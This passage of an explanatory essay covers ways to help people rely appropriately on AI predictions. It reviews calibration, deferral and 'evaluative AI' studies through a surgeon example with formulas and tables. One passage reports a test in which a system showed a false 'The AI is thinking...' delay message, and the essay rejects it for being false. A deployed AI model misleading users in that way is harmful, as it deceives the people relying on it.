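The model's chance of being right can come from a confidence score, but the surgeon's own chance is harder to find. Asking her may not help. In a small study, Ma and colleagues found that people's stated confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Her record on similar cases would be better evidence, but she may have judged very few of them. Ma and colleagues therefore used each participant's inferred decision rules, described earlier, to predict what she would have answered in similar cases with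 known outcomes. They then calculated:

chance of being right = average over the similar cases of [w × result + (1 − w) × 0.5]

w = α / (α + distance)

The result is 1 if the person's predicted answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The distance measures how much the similar case differs from the current one in its recorded features. An identical case has a weight of 1, so its result counts fully. A very different case has a weight near 0, so it contributes about 0.5, the chance of guessing correctly between two answers. Ma and colleagues used the ten most similar cases and set α to 2.

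Suppose the surgeon's rules give the right answer for eight of ten similar patients. Five patients are at a distance of 0.5, so their weight is 0.8, and the rules are right about all of them. The other five are at a distance of 2, so their weight is 0.5, and the rules are right about three. Each right answer counts as 0.9 for a closer patient and 0.75 for a more distant one, and each wrong answer for a distant patient counts as 0.25. The average is 72.5%. If the model's score is 76%, the system will favour the model, although a simple count would have given the surgeon 80% and favoured the surgeon. The choice of α can therefore decide which one the system favours. Ma and colleagues based α on the typical distance between cases in their data and acknowledged that other values might work better.

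In a test of the method on 30 people, their rules correctly predicted 80.7% of their later answers. When only the person or only the model was right, comparing their chances of being correct identified the right one 76.4% of the time, compared with 66.7% for trusting the model whenever its confidence was above 70%.

In the main experiment, Ma and colleagues used the comparison in three ways. The model was right 70% of the time.

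| What participants saw | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| No model | 72.1% |
| Prediction and the model's confidence | 72.0% |
| Prediction and both chances of being right | 75.8% |
| Prediction, after a first answer if the person was more likely to be right | 76.7% |
| Explanation, with the prediction only if the model was more likely to be right | 75.4% |

With the best version, people got about one more answer in 20 right than people working alone, and it was the only version significantly better than showing the model's confidence. The improvement came mainly from people following fewer wrong predictions. People followed correct predictions about as often in every version.

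The main weakness is that the estimate uses only recorded features. If the surgeon has noticed something that isn't in the record, her true chance of being right may be much higher than the estimate, and a low estimate could lead her to abandon a correct decision. She might also ignore the estimate. About a quarter of the participants who saw both chances said they had paid no attention to them, and some doubted that a computer could know how good they were.

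### Correcting people's confidence in themselves

The hospital wouldn't need this estimate if the surgeon could judge her own chances accurately. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tested three ways of making people's confidence match their accuracy. The 241 participants predicted strangers' incomes without a model. One group had to think of reasons why each answer might be wrong. Another could bet coins on their answers. A third did 20 practice cases first, then saw the right answers and a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy.

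People who thought of opposing reasons, got feedback, or placed bets all made more accurate predictions than people with no such help. Thinking of opposing reasons and getting feedback also improved the calibration of people's confidence, but betting didn't improve it significantly. People without help rated their confidence as more appropriate than people in the opposing-reasons and feedback groups rated theirs, although it was less appropriate.

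In a further experiment, 117 people worked with a model that was right 75% of the time and showed its confidence. Half of them first did the practice session with feedback. When these people disagreed with the model, they were more likely than the others to go with whichever answer was held with more confidence, their own or the model's. They rejected fewer right predictions, but how often they followed wrong ones did not differ significantly.

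Their final decisions were also more accurate, though this may have had little to do with how they used the model. Their first answers were already right 78% of the time, and their accuracy didn't improve significantly after they saw the predictions. The practice session had shown them the right answers to 20 extra cases, so they may have become better at guessing incomes.

Better-calibrated self-confidence can also do harm when the model's confidence is misleading. If the surgeon is right but only 65% sure, and the model is wrong but 90% confident, she will make a mistake by following whichever is more confident. The group with feedback made more errors than the other group on cases where the model was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Ma and colleagues argue that such cases are a minority when the model's scores are calibrated, so the benefits should usually outweigh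 the harm.

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, studied people who misjudge their overall performance. Their 249 participants answered six logic questions with the help of a model that was right two-thirds of the time, then estimated how many they had got right. People who overestimated their score switched to the model's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for those who estimated it correctly. This doesn't prove that overconfidence made them reject the advice, because rejecting correct advice also lowers a person's score, which makes any given estimate more likely to be too high.

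Half of the participants then had a short tutorial. They answered four more questions, saw the right answers, and read why their own mistakes were mistakes. Afterwards, people judged their performance more accurately on six new questions. The effect on their decisions seemed to depend on how they had misjudged themselves before:

| Right final answers after disagreeing with the model | Before tutorial | After tutorial |
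|---|---|---|
| People who had overrated themselves | 27% | 41% |
| People who had underrated themselves | 68% | 44% |

The improvement narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance, which He and colleagues had made stricter because they were testing several hypotheses. The decline was significant, but the tutorial had no significant effect across all participants. He and colleagues suggest that people who had underrated themselves learned that they were better than they thought, saw the model make a mistake, and became too reluctant to follow its advice.

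Luck may explain much of both changes. With only six questions, a person's score can easily be 20 percentage points above or below her true ability. People who score unusually well by luck are likely to underestimate their score, and they will probably do worse next time even without a tutorial. The reverse is true of people who score unusually badly. The table compares people with their own earlier performance, not with similar people who had no tutorial, so it can't separate the tutorial's effect from the effect of luck. A hospital should still be wary of giving every surgeon a tutorial designed to correct overconfidence, because some will already be underconfident.

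### Requiring a first answer or a pause

Another approach is to make people think about the case before they accept a prediction, which doesn't require measuring their ability. Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions in 2021: showing the prediction only on request, asking for an answer first, and making people wait before the prediction appeared. According to He and colleagues, these reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. But people tend to dislike the extra work, and a busy surgeon might find ways to avoid it.

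Asking people to answer before they see the model's prediction can't be a complete solution. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed already required this, and people still followed many wrong predictions. Ma and colleagues also warn that if the model agrees with a person's first answer, the person may become very sure of it even when both are wrong.

Making people more cautious can lower accuracy even when it improves their discernment. Suppose a pause makes the surgeon 10 percentage points less likely to follow wrong predictions and 5 points less likely to follow right ones. With a model that is right 80% of the time, and two possible answers, her accuracy changes by

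0.8 × (−5) − 0.2 × (−10) = −2 points

With a model that is right 60% of the time, the same pause would raise her accuracy by 1 point.

### Adapting the advice to the user

A system could interrupt the surgeon only when she is likely to rely on it badly. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, used people's current trust to decide when to interrupt. Participants answered 30 questions each and saw the right answer after every one. They then rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them. Lay people answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms.

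Doctors' trust was a good predictor of their mistakes. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the model's wrong diagnoses that conflicted with their own, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the right ones, compared with 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason then had the system respond to these ratings. If trust fell below 5, it added an explanation supporting its prediction, and if trust rose above 8, it added reasons why the prediction might be wrong. They measured the effect by inappropriate reliance, which is the share of right predictions that people rejected plus the share of wrong predictions that people followed, counting only disagreements. This equals 100 minus discernment in percentage points, so a lower figure means better discernment.

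Supporting explanations reduced inappropriate reliance by 9% to 38% when trust was low, depending on the task and whether the AI was overconfident. Opposing explanations reduced it by 19% to 36% when trust was high. These figures leave out the many decisions people made when their trust was moderate or when they already agreed with the AI. Showing explanations all the time worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

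Most of these tests used a simulated AI, but one used a small language model that wrote its own reasons. In that test, inappropriate reliance in disagreements fell from 83.5% to 68.2% when trust was very low or very high, though each group had only 30 people.

These are some of the best results for any use of explanations, but the explanations may not account for all of the improvement. People who read a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, which also gave them more time to think. In a separate test, a 10-second pause with no explanation reduced inappropriate reliance when trust was high. When trust was low, showing the message "The AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds didn't help. The message was false, so a hospital shouldn't use this method even if it worked. The support people received also affected their later trust, so low-trust people in one group may have differed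 from low-trust people in another.

In practice, the user's trust is hard to know. A surgeon is unlikely to rate the system after every patient, and she may not learn the outcome for days. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of inferring trust from earlier interactions, such as the AI's recent accuracy, and none reliably identified very low or very high trust.

Trust is also an imperfect signal, even when a system can measure it. As Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge, a surgeon who greatly trusts a model that is right 99% of the time doesn't need a warning about every prediction. A surgeon may also have a good reason for low trust, and giving her only reasons that support the prediction is then uncomfortably close to the persuasion that Critch and Krueger warned against. The hospital could reduce this danger by telling her how the system chooses what to show.

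A system could also give advice only where it is likely to help. In the 2023 experiment by Ma and colleagues, people in one group saw an explanation but no prediction when they seemed more likely than the model to be right. This protected them from wrong predictions better than showing them both their own chance of being right and the model's. But when the hidden prediction was right, they did worse than people who could see it. Some seemed to get used to working without the model, and when its prediction was right but its confidence was low, they did worse than people who always saw the prediction and confidence score.

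Srinivasan and Thomason describe how Bhatt and colleagues (2025) used a learning algorithm to choose which kind of support each user should get, based on how well that user had done with each kind before. Srinivasan and Thomason object that this method assumes people keep responding to the same support in the same way. A surgeon who has just followed a bad prediction may respond very differently to the next one.

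### Sending each case to the surgeon or the model

All these methods leave the final decision to the surgeon, who can still set the weight badly. A deferral rule removes that possibility by giving each case to either the surgeon or the model. When all mistakes are equally serious, the rule is:

send the case to the surgeon if (chance that she is right − chance that the model is right) × cost of a mistake > cost of her time

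Suppose a hospital has the following records for 200 patients who might need an intensive-care bed.

| Kind of patient | Patients | Model right | Surgeon right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 120 | 114 (95%) | 102 (85%) |
| Complicated history | 50 | 35 (70%) | 40 (80%) |
| Unusual condition | 30 | 15 (50%) | 21 (70%) |
| Total | 200 | 164 | 163 |

If the hospital ignores the surgeon's time, the rule sends the routine patients to the model and the others to her. Together they get 114 + 40 + 21 = 175 decisions right, 11 more than the model alone, and she judges only 80 patients. Suppose instead that the hospital counts her time on one patient as equivalent to 0.15 of a mistake. Her advantage with complicated patients is only 0.10, so they go to the model as well. She then judges only the 30 unusual patients, and the total falls to 170. If some mistakes are worse than others, the hospital should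 compare the expected harm from the surgeon's mistakes with that from the model's, instead of how often each is right.

A statistical combination uses both judgements on every case. The surgeon enters her answer without seeing the prediction, and software calculates a probability from both. The method that Kerrigan and colleagues used on images works this way, but it assumes that the person's errors and the model's are nearly independent. To avoid that assumption, the hospital could look up past patients for whom the surgeon and the model gave the same two answers as for the current patient. If the surgeon thought a bed was needed and the model gave a score of 40% for 50 past patients, and 30 of them needed a bed, the combined probability would be 60%.

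It is difficult to get enough cases. If the surgeon and the model each use ten levels of confidence, there are 100 possible pairs. With 2,000 past patients, an average pair has only 20, so an estimated probability of around 50% has a typical error of about 11 percentage points. The hospital could use fewer levels or fit a smooth curve through the data, but it would have to assume that neighbouring pairs are similar.

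Deferral needs less data, but it uses only one of the two judgements for each patient. Once the model handles every routine patient, the hospital also stops learning how well the surgeon would have judged them, so its records of her accuracy can go out of date. She may lose practice too. Sending her a small random sample of routine patients would help with both problems.

### Private information and responsibility

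The strongest objection to these rules is that they can miss what only the surgeon knows. A deferral rule sorts patients by their recorded features. In the example of the professor, whose broken leg isn't recorded, such a rule would still rely on the equation that predicts he will go to the cinema. A combination includes the surgeon's judgement, but normally weights it by her average accuracy. If she is right 70% of the time, the software may give her judgement no extra weight when she has seen something decisive. Letting her enter how likely she is to be right in each case would help if she could estimate this well.

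The rules also carry errors in the data into decisions. Staff at the child-welfare hotline were less likely to follow the faulty risk scores, but a rule that gave cases to the model would have applied those scores.

Another difficulty is that a surgeon can hardly be held responsible for a decision that software made before she saw the patient, or for a combined answer she thinks is wrong. Letting her override the rule, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require for high-risk systems, would solve this. But if she can override it whenever she likes, she is again deciding how much weight to give the prediction.

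The hospital could reduce this problem by allowing overrides but checking them. It might ask her to record the fact that justifies each one, then compare her decisions with the rule's. If her overrides are usually right when she cites a faulty sensor but usually wrong when she cites a general impression, both will know which kind to keep. This keeps her responsible for the decision without assuming that every exception she sees is real, which was Dawes, Faust and Meehl's worry.

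In their 2024 paper, Ma and colleagues raised a milder version of the objection against their own earlier method. They wrote that changing the interface to steer people towards one party may compromise those people's autonomy. Training the surgeon's self-confidence avoids this because she still decides what to do with that confidence.

### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposed withholding the recommendation instead. He argued that a prediction followed by an explanation leaves people to accept or reject someone else's answer. Experts usually think of several possible answers and look for evidence that distinguishes between them. Miller's alternative, "evaluative AI", lets the person choose the hypotheses and shows the evidence for and against each.

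Suppose the surgeon has a patient with a fever after an operation. She suspects an infected wound but is also considering a blood clot. The system shows her which facts in the record support each diagnosis and which count against it. It doesn't say which is likelier, so she can't simply follow a wrong prediction. She might notice a test result that doesn't fit a clot well, or realise that the strongest evidence for an infection comes from a sample she knows was contaminated.

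Le, Miller and colleagues tested the idea in *Towards the New XAI* (2024). They used the weight of evidence, a measure Alvarez-Melis and colleagues used for explanations, to show participants the evidence for and against each possible answer. These participants made more accurate decisions than those who saw a recommendation with an explanation, or an explanation alone. They also relied on the model less, but under-relied on it slightly more than those who saw a recommendation.

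This method will probably lead to some under-reliance. If the model is much more accurate than the surgeon, its prediction may be the most useful thing it can give her, and withholding it makes her combine the evidence herself, which Kuncel concluded people do badly. She might also never think of the right hypothesis, and then the system wouldn't show her the evidence for it unless it could suggest other hypotheses. And she has to evaluate evidence for every patient, even in routine cases where she could have accepted a prediction in a second.

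Withholding the answer also doesn't fully prevent people from following the model. If a system shows ten facts in favour of an infection and one against, people can easily guess its prediction. The evidence also comes from the model, so it can mislead in the same way, as asthma did in the pneumonia data. Miller's method seems most suitable when the person has time and expertise and the model isn't much more accurate than she is.

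### What each method needs

A method can only be as good as the information it uses, and the methods differ greatly in how much they need.

| Method | About the person | About the model | About the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing chances | Her likely answers on similar cases | A calibrated confidence score | Features that identify similar cases |
| Correcting self-confidence | Her confidence and results in practice cases | A confidence score to compare with her own | Nothing extra |
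| First answer or pause | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing extra |
| Support chosen by trust | Her trust at that moment | Nothing, though its accuracy should matter | Reasons for and against the prediction |
| Deferral | Her accuracy on each kind of case | Its accuracy on each kind of case | Which kind it is |
| Combination | Her past answers, matched with the model's and the outcomes | Its past scores for the same cases | Her answer and the model's score |
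| Evidence without a recommendation | The hypotheses she is considering | How strongly it treats each fact as evidence | The recorded facts |

A pause is the easiest method to introduce because it needs no records, but for the same reason it slows the surgeon down equally for right and wrong predictions. Combining her answer with the model's prediction can make much better use of her judgement, but only after the hospital has recorded her answer, the model's prediction and the outcome for each of many patients. She must answer before seeing the prediction, or the hospital can't tell from the records what she adds.

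The hospital can quickly collect such records on how long operations take. A bank could compare its loan officers with the model only on the applicants it accepted, who may be quite different from those it rejected.

The records also have to be recent. If the hospital replaces its scheduling model, its data on the surgeon's own estimates remain useful, but it has to work out which patients the new model gets wrong and how often she gets the same ones wrong. It can do this before the surgeon sees the new predictions, by running the new model on past operations for which the hospital kept her first estimates.
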